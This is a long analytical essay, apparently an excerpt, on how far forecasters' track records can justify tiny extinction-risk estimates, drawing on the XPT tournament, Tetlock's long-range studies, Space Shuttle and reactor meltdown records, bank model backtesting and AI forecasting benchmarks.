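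Selection by outcome can also happen without anyone intending it. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had settled by January 2024. It could only have settled that early if the answer was yes. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. After two years about four will have happened, and the other 96 questions will still be open. On the settled questions, a forecaster who correctly said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, and one who said 90% gets 0.01, where lower is better. Questions about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050 work the same way, so until 2050 any record of settled questions will favour pessimists.

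### What better records can fix

Giving everyone the same questions removes differences in difficulty, but a contest can still have too few questions to show who is better. In one contest, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much from question to question that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time.

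Fixing the list of questions in advance and scoring every question on it prevents people from choosing cases by outcome. Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if every possible answer could be confirmed by the scoring date. That rule would exclude the question about Sudan, but also nearly every question about long-run catastrophes. For evaluators who want to focus on extremes, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that remain proper. Under these scores, their extremist forecaster ranks last again.

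Comparing forecasters with a simple baseline shows how much of a score comes from easy questions or borrowed information. On ForecastBench, the obvious baseline is the market price. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did demonstrably worse than the market, while none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The institute's own AI models scored about 51.5 on market questions without seeing the price and 68.1 after seeing it, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

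Evaluators can also report results separately by field and by range of stated probability. Lerch and colleagues point out that it is safe to group results by forecast but not by outcome. An honest forecaster's 1% forecasts should come true about 1% of the time, but there is no similar rule for what probabilities the forecaster should have given to the events that happened. Separate results would show the opposite errors in politics and economics, and how few forecasts a record contains in the range that matters for extinction. If a forecaster with 5,000 settled questions gave less than 1% to only 40 of them, and none of those 40 events happened, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on how often such events occur, which is higher than the XPT experts' median for extinction from any cause.

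## Whether forecasting skill carries over to rare and unfamiliar events

Most records contain too few forecasts below 1% to show directly how well a forecaster judges events that unlikely. A record could still support an extinction estimate if the skill behind good forecasts of elections and prices carries over to rare, unfamiliar events. Premises 3 and 4 assume that it does, but researchers have only partly tested this.

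### The alien landing

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against premise 4 on the example of a superb election forecaster who predicts an alien landing and would convince nobody. They point out that judging a forecaster requires a reference class, just as forecasting does. Elections are the wrong class for judging a forecast about aliens and, in their view, one about extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past events can be more or less similar to the one being forecast. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data is used, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI harder still. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people,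 but none of those involved a superintelligent system or the loss of control over one.

The alien example is persuasive partly because a landing is so improbable. Suppose the chance of one next year is one in a billion, and a forecaster with this record would be a thousand times more likely to announce a landing if it were coming than if it weren't. The announcement then raises the chance to about one in a million. Hardly anyone would notice that increase, even though the forecaster's record made the announcement strong evidence.

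The intuition changes when the question is less exotic. Suppose a new virus appears. An excellent election forecaster gives it a 5% chance of causing a pandemic, and someone with a terrible record gives it 50%. Neither has ever forecast a disease. Most people would probably lean towards 5%, which means they think some of the skill carries over.

A defender of premise 4 can also point out that superforecasters never knew much about most of the events they forecast, and weren't specialists in subjects like Greek politics or the gold market. On this view, their skill lies in finding a workable method for a hard question. They look for several reference classes, split the question into parts, and adjust their estimate as news comes in. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, cite research showing that better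 forecasters consider opposing arguments, revise their estimates more closely in line with probability theory, and distinguish more degrees of uncertainty. These habits should also help with unfamiliar questions, though less as the evidence gets scarcer.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no method produces good forecasts without useful evidence. They looked at the explanations XPT participants wrote and found no special models or knowledge, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. In one scenario, an AI lowers the Earth's temperature because computers run faster in the cold.

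Tetlock and colleagues call the two camps Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. The Meliorists argue that giving top forecasters no extra weight would require certainty that an abrupt break has made the past useless as a guide. This is a good argument against a weight of exactly zero, but the right weight could still be close to zero.

Giving the superforecasters' record a little weight doesn't change a combined estimate much. Someone who finds the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the experts' 3% equally credible might average them to 1.69%. That average falls to 1.25% if the record makes the superforecasters' figure twice as credible, and to 0.62% if it makes the figure ten times as credible.

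The effect is weaker still when the estimates are further apart. In Clancy's calculation of the returns to science, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 143 times the superforecasters'. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, but even someone who found them ten times as credible as the experts' would get an average about 14 times the superforecasters' figure. Using the low figure in such a calculation therefore requires near certainty that it is right.

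### What would decide between them

A direct test would select forecasters by their accuracy on familiar questions, then give them questions increasingly unlike those, with longer horizons, new fields and lower probabilities. Their lead over other forecasters should disappear as soon as the questions change in kind if their skill is specific to a reference class, but shrink gradually if it comes from a general method. The test would also need to compare them with specialists in the new fields and with a mechanical rule such as "nothing changes", because they might beat the general public just by making more effort.

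Tetlock and colleagues want both camps to say in advance what would change their minds. In their illustration, Skeptics predict that expertise makes no difference to accuracy more than five years ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around that guess. Meliorists predict an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These figures are effect sizes, which express the difference between groups in standard deviations. Nobody appears to have run the full test with probabilities as low as the extinction estimates, but two studies cover parts of it.

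### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 XPT questions had settled. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, with horizons of up to about three years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be luck. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

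Both sides can cite this result. Generalists matched specialists in the specialists' own fields, which suggests that general skill can make up for a lack of knowledge. But superforecasters earned their title by forecasting better than other people, and after a modest change of subject and time horizon they only matched experts who had not been selected for accuracy.

Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Always forecasting no catastrophe works well in any period without one, so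 these comparisons give little information about skill at judging catastrophes.

The AI questions gave the participants more trouble. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
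| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. All four outcomes depend on how fast AI improves in general, so together they may favour the experts by little more than a single outcome does, which is between about 2 to 1 and about 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the outcomes as independent.

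The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Their better forecasts of AI progress may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast change in their own field. Even real insight into AI progress would not make someone a good judge of whether advanced AI would kill everyone.

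### What a near-zero correlation shows

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-run risk the institute examined. So even if forecasting skill carries over perfectly to such risks, following the most accurate participants in this tournament would not help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%.

The result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because it relates accuracy to opinions and nobody knows which opinions are right. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%. Two forecasters with good short-run records say 0.5% and 2%, and two with bad records say 0.1% and 10%. The good forecasters are much closer to the truth, so their skill has carried over. But on a logarithmic scale, both pairs average 1% and the correlation between accuracy and the estimates is zero. In this example, the good forecasters' skill shows in how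 close together their estimates are.

A strong correlation wouldn't have settled much either. Someone who habitually expects nothing dramatic will score well in quiet years and also give low estimates of extinction risk, so accuracy in those years can correlate with low estimates whatever the true risk is. No such correlation appeared in the XPT, which is slightly surprising because the no-change rule did so well there. Perhaps the surprises in AI offset the effect.

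Luck also weakens the observed correlation. Participants answered only a selection of the short-run questions, so their scores are only a rough measure of their skill. A standard formula estimates the observed correlation by multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If a quarter of the variation came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. With all 169 participants included, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant. A moderate relationship between skill and opinion could therefore have gone undetected.

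### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts collected years earlier. In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar list of questions and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Of these 34, eleven specialized in proliferation, nine specialized in border conflicts, and the rest had advanced training in other subjects. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

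By 2022 all the outcomes were known. Three countries had declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores. The "no change" rule assigns a 0% probability to change on every question.

| Question and horizon | Specialists | Non-specialists | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
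| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Proliferation specialists forecast clearly better than non-specialists over 25 years. Almost all of their advantage came from better distinguishing the countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that wouldn't. Their resolution was 0.046, twice the non-specialists' 0.023, while their calibration error was nearly the same, at 0.002 compared with 0.003. On average, the specialists gave 72% to countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Of the specialists' forecasts above 50%, 23% turned out wrong, compared with 45%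 of the non-specialists', so the specialists weren't simply predicting proliferation more often.

Border specialists had no such advantage. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on border questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas the causes of secession are much less clear. If so, knowledge helps with distant forecasts only in fields with durable principles to learn, and nobody knows whether extinction from AI belongs to such a field.

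The specialists' advantage on proliferation had an effect size of 0.40. On the illustrative bets, that is four standard deviations from the Skeptics' guess and one and a third from the Meliorists'. The border result was close to zero, as the Skeptics would expect. Both findings come from very few people, and all the nuclear declarations came from three countries. The specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues removed easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, and the lead grew slightly when they recalculated the scores as if Iran had built a bomb.

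For premise 4, the study gives some reassurance about long horizons. Error grew with time, but after 25 years the specialists' Brier score on proliferation was still less than half that of the no-change rule. The study provides much less evidence about rare events, because the researchers chose events with a 5% to 25% chance of happening over 25 years to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They describe the result as easy questions in a placid period of history. The study also didn't test general forecasting skill, because it compared specialists with generally educated non-specialists who weren't superforecasters.

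In 1997 participants also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to the extinction questions. Proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others gave it 13% and 18%. No country used one, so the specialists got the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The ranking depends on a single event that nobody can repeat. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding a nuclear war for 25 years.

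The two groups' forecasts converged for longer horizons, at 29% and 30% for nuclear war within 50 years and 40% and 42% within 100 years. As in the XPT, knowing who had been more accurate gave no reason to prefer a higher or lower long-run estimate.

### Very small probabilities

The 25-year study also couldn't show how well people handle probabilities below 1%. Its scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and participants had to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all judgements were zero. Someone who thought Sweden had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons gave the same answer as someone who thought it had one chance in 100,000.

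Good forecasters make fine distinctions on ordinary questions. When researchers rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to coarser values, accuracy fell. How much accuracy a forecaster lost depended mainly on skill, effort, experience and training, and less on being good with numbers. But distinguishing 62% from 67% on many similar questions is a different task from distinguishing 0.01% from 1% on events that almost never happen.

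Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but tend to give it too high a probability once someone asks them to think about it. Being asked about the event can therefore distort their estimates. People also usually act as if a rare event were less likely than it is in experiments where they learn about it by seeing repeated outcomes. Nobody can learn about extinction that way, so forecasters have only descriptions and arguments to go on.

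In the XPT's first survey of the public, 912 college graduates answered in percentages. Their median estimates of the probability of extinction were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. In a follow-up, respondents saw known probabilities of rare events and answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

Both estimates fell sharply, but the ratio between them changed little. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. Respondents may have had a fairly steady sense of how the dangers compare but almost no sense of how large they are. Two pairs of medians can't establish this, though it would fit the distinction between sorting events and labelling them with probabilities. A record of ordinary forecasts can show that someone sorts events well, but the size of an extinction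 estimate depends on the labelling.

The follow-up introduced the odds format and the list of examples together, so their effects can't be distinguished. Showing the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, would separate them. The definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, may also have caused confusion. Vasco Grilo, a reader who commented on Morris's post, suspects that many XPT participants pictured the deaths of 99% or 99.99% of people. Meeting the definition would require the deaths of about 99.99994%, which Grilo thinks is much less likely.

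The institute planned a project on these problems. Morris describes two tests for skilled forecasters with good incentives: whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. The institute was also trying out comparisons, asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The answers could affect policy, because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. When the institute published the XPT's accuracy results in 2025, it still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

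Testing for contradictions has the advantage that nobody has to wait for outcomes. A constant yearly risk of 1%, for example, adds up to 63.4% over a century, because

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634.

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance next year and a 1% chance over the whole century contradicts themselves, unless they expect the danger to disappear. In the 25-year study, forecasts for longer periods differed from the values given by this formula by an average of 8 percentage points, and from the simple sum of the risks by 10. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Coherence and accuracy therefore went together in that study, at probabilities far above the XPT's lowest estimates.

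### Good records that failed

The 2008 financial crisis shows that a good record may not hold when conditions change. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a critique of Tetlock's research by practitioners in risk and insurance, notes that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable to that year's extreme events. To see how this can happen, suppose a fund makes a steady profit every month but has a 1% chance each month of losing everything. After five years, about 55% of such funds will still have a perfect record, and they will look better than a safer fund whose profits go up and down.

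Credit ratings failed in a similar way. Rating agencies had graded corporate bonds for decades, and companies with the top grade very rarely defaulted. Before 2008 the agencies gave the same grade to many securities backed by American home loans, and a large share of them later lost that grade or defaulted.

The error is easiest to see in a simplified security, built from 100 home loans, that pays in full unless more than 20 of the borrowers default. Each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting. If defaults are independent, the security fails about one time in 50 million. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a slump in house prices, during which 30% of borrowers default, and that about 3.7% default in normal times. The average default rate is still 5%, but the security now fails about one time in 20.

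Rating corporate bonds gave the agencies little practice with this problem, because a company's default depends much more on its own business. In the new task, the agencies were still rating debt and using the same grades, but the losses had a different cause. Similarity of subject is therefore a poor guide to whether skill will carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor use a better criterion, which is whether the same kind of process produces the old events and the new ones.

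### When the argument itself may be wrong

The figure of one in 50 million came from a correct calculation based on a false assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that the possibility of such errors limits how far any tiny estimate of a catastrophic risk can be trusted. The calculated probability is the chance of the event if the argument is sound, but the chance that the theory, model or arithmetic is wrong is often far greater than the calculated risk. Their test case is the set of risk calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

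Let p be the probability that the argument gives, e the chance that the argument is flawed, and q the probability of the event if it is flawed. The overall probability is then

(1 − e) × p + e × q.

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and the risk when the argument is flawed, q, is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. If q is also one in a billion, the overall risk stays at one in a billion. The possibility of error therefore makes the estimate depend on q, which the original argument doesn't establish, but it doesn't prove that the risk is high.

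Model error matters much less for larger estimates. With a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, an estimate of 3% becomes 2.7% to 12.7%, depending on q, while an estimate of one in a million becomes 0.9 in a million to 10%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, so it depends far more on sound reasoning than the experts' 3% for 2100 does. Forecasters may already have allowed for the chance that their reasoning is flawed. If so, anyone who reported one in a million must think that e × q is no larger than that.

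Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that the chance of error in the risk estimate itself "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". They conclude that even careful estimates of extinction risk must end up as guesses, since no model can give the probability that it is wrong.

A track record can help a little, because it shows how often a forecaster's confident reasoning has failed before. If someone has called 300 independent events practically impossible and none has happened, the rule of three puts their failure rate on such questions below 1%, which is an upper limit on e for questions of the same kind. To bring the estimate down to one in a million, q would have to be no more than one in 10,000, and the record contains no information about q.

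### AI forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems' accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to one side would arise by chance 41% of the time. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The superforecasters' answers dated from 2024, and the institute planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

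Like the human records, these results leave open whether forecasting skill carries over to rare and unfamiliar events. The institute considers the benchmark's market questions a better test of human-like skill than the dataset questions, because the market questions often need judgement about novel, one-off events. But "novel" here usually means something like an election in a country the system has not forecast before, and the outcome is known soon. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that there is less evidence on how such forecasters handle long-term, society-wide or "truly weird" events.

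Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since all three could have reasoned from the same facts and made the same mistake. The two systems also gave a 1% and 2.2% chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander, who supports the campaign for such a treaty, set these estimates aside, saying the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are good.

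That is the reference-class argument again, and it may well be right. Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first time they challenge one's own view. People can always use the argument against a forecast they dislike, unless they decide beforehand which questions a track record covers.

AI forecasters would make it cheaper to test directly whether forecasting skill transfers to unfamiliar questions, though the outcomes would take just as long to arrive. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, 3,000 forecasts on questions ranging from familiar to very strange would cost about $24,000.

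## Records built from many rare events

People have occasionally tested estimates of rare disasters directly, mostly in engineering and banking. Organisations in these fields take the same risk repeatedly, so if someone has recorded how often they expect it to end in disaster, others can count how often it does.

### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident of 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported this gap in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

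The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and had two fatal accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*. If every flight had the same probability p of a loss, the probability of exactly two losses is

9,045 × p² × (1 − p)¹³³,

where 9,045 is the number of ways to choose two flights out of 135. This comes to about 24% for the engineers' figure and about one in 1.1 million for the managers', so the outcome favours the engineers by roughly 260,000 to 1. Each loss favours them by 1,000 to 1, and the 133 safe flights reduce the combined ratio to about a quarter.

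But Feynman compared the two figures only because a Shuttle had been lost, and no commission checks the estimates for spacecraft that haven't crashed. A fairer test excludes the first 25 flights, which ended with the loss of Challenger. The remaining 110 flights, with one loss, still favour the engineers' figure by about 335 to 1.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger favoured the managers' risk estimate over the engineers' by only 1.3 to 1. NASA officials still cited the agency's history of successful crewed missions to argue that the risk was tiny. Feynman pointed out that confirming a figure like 1 in 100,000 would take an inordinate number of flights.

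The engineers' figure was probably also too low. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct how the risk changed over time. He found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) give the reconstructed risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. At that rate, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that even a detailed analysis just before Challenger would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, because it would have missed dangers that only the accidents revealed.

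The engineers also disagreed. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300 and its managers again said 1 in 100,000. The safety officer for the launch range simply counted failures among earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Anyone could have used the count of earlier flights to reject the managers' figure before the first launch.

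### Reactor meltdowns

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated how often the core of a nuclear reactor would melt. No American commercial reactor of the kind they studied had melted down, so Rasmussen's team traced thousands of sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the results. They arrived at about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

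By January 2026 the world's power reactors had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At the 1975 rate, there should have been about one core melt. There have been more, but researchers disagree about how many. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four by the end of 2011. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight by the end of 2012. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten by 2021, but it includes any damage to the core. The last column below gives the chance of at least as many accidents as each source counts if the 1975 rate were right for every reactor.

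| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 145 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima three times | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 14 million |

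Every list includes Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Rose and Sweeting also include a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. Raju omits that accident but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, which Rose and Sweeting omit. Both lists exclude military and experimental reactors. The lists differ partly because there is no authoritative public record of nuclear plant accidents, according to *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014).

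Even a single accident can be hard to classify. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, reports that months after the Three Mile Island accident, people still assumed the core hadn't melted, though about half of it had. A forecasting question about whether a meltdown would occur that year could easily have been resolved incorrectly.

Raju counts each of the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima, because each also contributed its own operating time to the total. That is reasonable for an average rate. But the chances in the table assume independent accidents, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so it is better to count Fukushima once when testing the 1975 figure.

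The choice of reactors makes an even bigger difference. Rasmussen's team studied only the water-cooled designs then in use in the United States, and warned against applying their figure to reactors built over the next 25 years, which they expected to be safer. By the end of 2011, American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years with one core melt in a commercial power plant, at Three Mile Island. The 1975 figure gives a 17% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record does little to refute it. Exactly one melt would be only about 2.4 times as likely if the true rate were five times higher. Including the rest of the world makes the test much stronger, but adds some reactors of types the team never studied.

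Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the 1975 figure was 4 to 10 times too low. The 1975 team had allowed for errors of about a factor of five in its accident probabilities, so it was somewhat overconfident. It still did far better than NASA's managers, even though both were estimating events that had hardly ever happened.

Manufacturers now publish much lower figures, and officials in India have cited a core-melt rate of one in 10 million reactor-years for one plant. Raju argues that past accidents nearly rule out such figures, even if safety has improved exponentially. This argument is weaker for new designs that have little in common with the reactors that melted down. By the rule of three, directly confirming the rate cited in India would take 30 million reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 72,000 years with today's 415 operating reactors.

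### Bank risk models

Banks can test their risk models far more often than reactor designers can, because they get a new outcome every trading day. A bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and a day with a larger loss is a breach. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, supervisors count the breaches over 250 days. A model with four or fewer breaches is in the "green zone", where there is little cause for concern.

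An accurate model should produce 2.5 breaches on average. A model that is breached on 2% of days, twice as often as it should be, still lands in the green zone 43.9% of the time, while an accurate model falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time. The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single cutoff keeps both kinds of error low, so it also defines an amber zone, from five to nine breaches, in which supervisors should ask for more information before acting.

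A bank can pass with four breaches, even though that result is slight evidence against its model. Exactly four breaches occur 13.4% of the time with an accurate model and 17.7% with the 2% model, so they are about 1.3 times as likely with the bad model.

A longer test would help. Over 1,000 days, or about four years, rejecting any model with 15 or more breaches would wrongly reject an accurate model about 8% of the time and wrongly accept a model with a true breach rate of 2% about 10% of the time. But by then the bank would probably have changed its model and its investments. Even this test only has to detect a twofold error in a probability of 1%, which is far easier to study than the probabilities in dispute over extinction.

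The Shuttle test was much more decisive, despite having fewer trials, because the rival estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. But each of these tests concerns a single repeated risk, so a bank whose model passes hasn't shown that its analysts could estimate the chance of a coup.

### A test for general forecasters

To test general skill with small probabilities, organisers would need several hundred different events, each with a probability between about 0.01% and 1%. Everyone would answer the same questions before any of the outcomes were known. Statisticians could supply some of the questions from long records, such as whether a named volcano will have a major eruption this year or whether an earthquake above a certain size will strike a particular district. Other questions would need more judgement:

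- Will a named bank fail this month?
- Will there be a successful coup in a named country this month?
- Will a regulator withdraw a particular medicine this year?
- Will a certain currency lose a third of its value within a month?

Base rates can give roughly the right range for such questions. For example, a country that has had one coup in 50 years has about a 0.17% chance of one in an average month. The forecaster then has to work out whether this month is more dangerous than usual. If every question had a reliable statistic, forecasters could do well in the contest mainly by looking things up.

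Organisers should choose questions by base rate, or at random from complete lists of banks and countries, rather than by a participant's own forecasts. If they kept only questions to which one forecaster had given less than 1%, they would keep that forecaster's worst underestimates and throw out many of the overestimates, which would make the comparison with other people unfair.

Participants should answer in odds, such as "1 in 3,000", since a scale in whole percentages would leave them only 0% and 1% to choose between. Karger and colleagues make the general point that forecasters can't express fine distinctions if the answer format doesn't allow them. The odds format may change people's answers, so organisers could give half the participants a scale with decimal percentages instead.

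The logarithmic score suits these questions because it separates forecasts of 0.01% from forecasts of 1% better than the Brier score does. Organisers shouldn't turn the forecasts into yes-or-no alarms and count the correct ones. Nikolopoulos shows that as events become rarer, the best warning threshold under several common measures of alarms moves towards zero or one, so these measures reward people who always raise the alarm or never do.

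Organisers also need to check how many of the questions depend on each other, as bank failures in the same month do. They can limit how many questions share a cause, spread the questions over different months, and publish the groups of related questions in advance. Afterwards they can leave out one group at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

Suppose such a contest has 500 independent questions, with true probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.01% and 1%. The average probability is about 0.215%, so only about one of the 500 events will happen. If exactly one does, the outcomes will favour an accurate forecaster by about 2,000 to 1 over someone whose probabilities are all ten times too high. If three happen, the outcomes will still clearly favour the accurate forecaster.

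Underestimates are much harder to detect than overestimates. There is about a 34% chance that none of the 500 events will happen, in which case the record will favour a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten times too low over an accurate one by 2.6 to 1. If one event happened, the record would favour the accurate forecaster by only about 4 to 1. With 3,000 questions, there would be roughly an 88% chance of at least four events, enough to favour the accurate forecaster by 30 to 1 or more. Several hundred questions can therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but identifying people who habitually dismiss them takes several thousand, or a set with probabilities concentrated near 1%.

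Published records rarely report forecasts this low separately. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions*, published in 2016 by the forecasting site Metaculus, covered the site's first 48 settled questions. Its better forecasters were well calibrated, especially at low probabilities, but the lowest group in the chart combined forecasts from 1% to 5%. Many people had answered each question, so the thousands of predictions were tested against only 48 outcomes.

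Prediction markets have settled many more questions, including some with prices below 1%. These prices are less reliable as probabilities, because someone who bets against a very unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a tiny profit, and fees can wipe out even that. Earthquake forecasting is closer to the proposed contest. Seismologists divide a region into many small areas, forecast the rate of earthquakes in each, and compare rival models by how much probability each gave to what then happened. This work shows that scoring many small probabilities is practical, but it tests statistical models of one kind of event, so it provides little evidence about people who forecast many kinds.

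### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

For some dangers, smaller versions of the disaster happen often enough to be counted. Asteroid impacts, wars and epidemics all become rarer as they become larger, and researchers have measured how quickly. Forecasters could estimate the probability that a new war will kill at least 10,000 people within five years, and do the same for 100,000 and a million. Organisers could score the forecasts for the lower death tolls against what happened, and use the measured decline in frequency to judge the forecasts for the higher ones.

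A common model for such patterns is a power law, in which raising the size threshold by a factor of m makes events that reach it mᵃ times as rare. Suppose a war with at least 100,000 deaths starts once a decade on average, and a is 0.5. A threshold of a billion deaths is 10,000 times as high, so wars that reach it would be 100 times as rare, starting once every 1,000 years on average.

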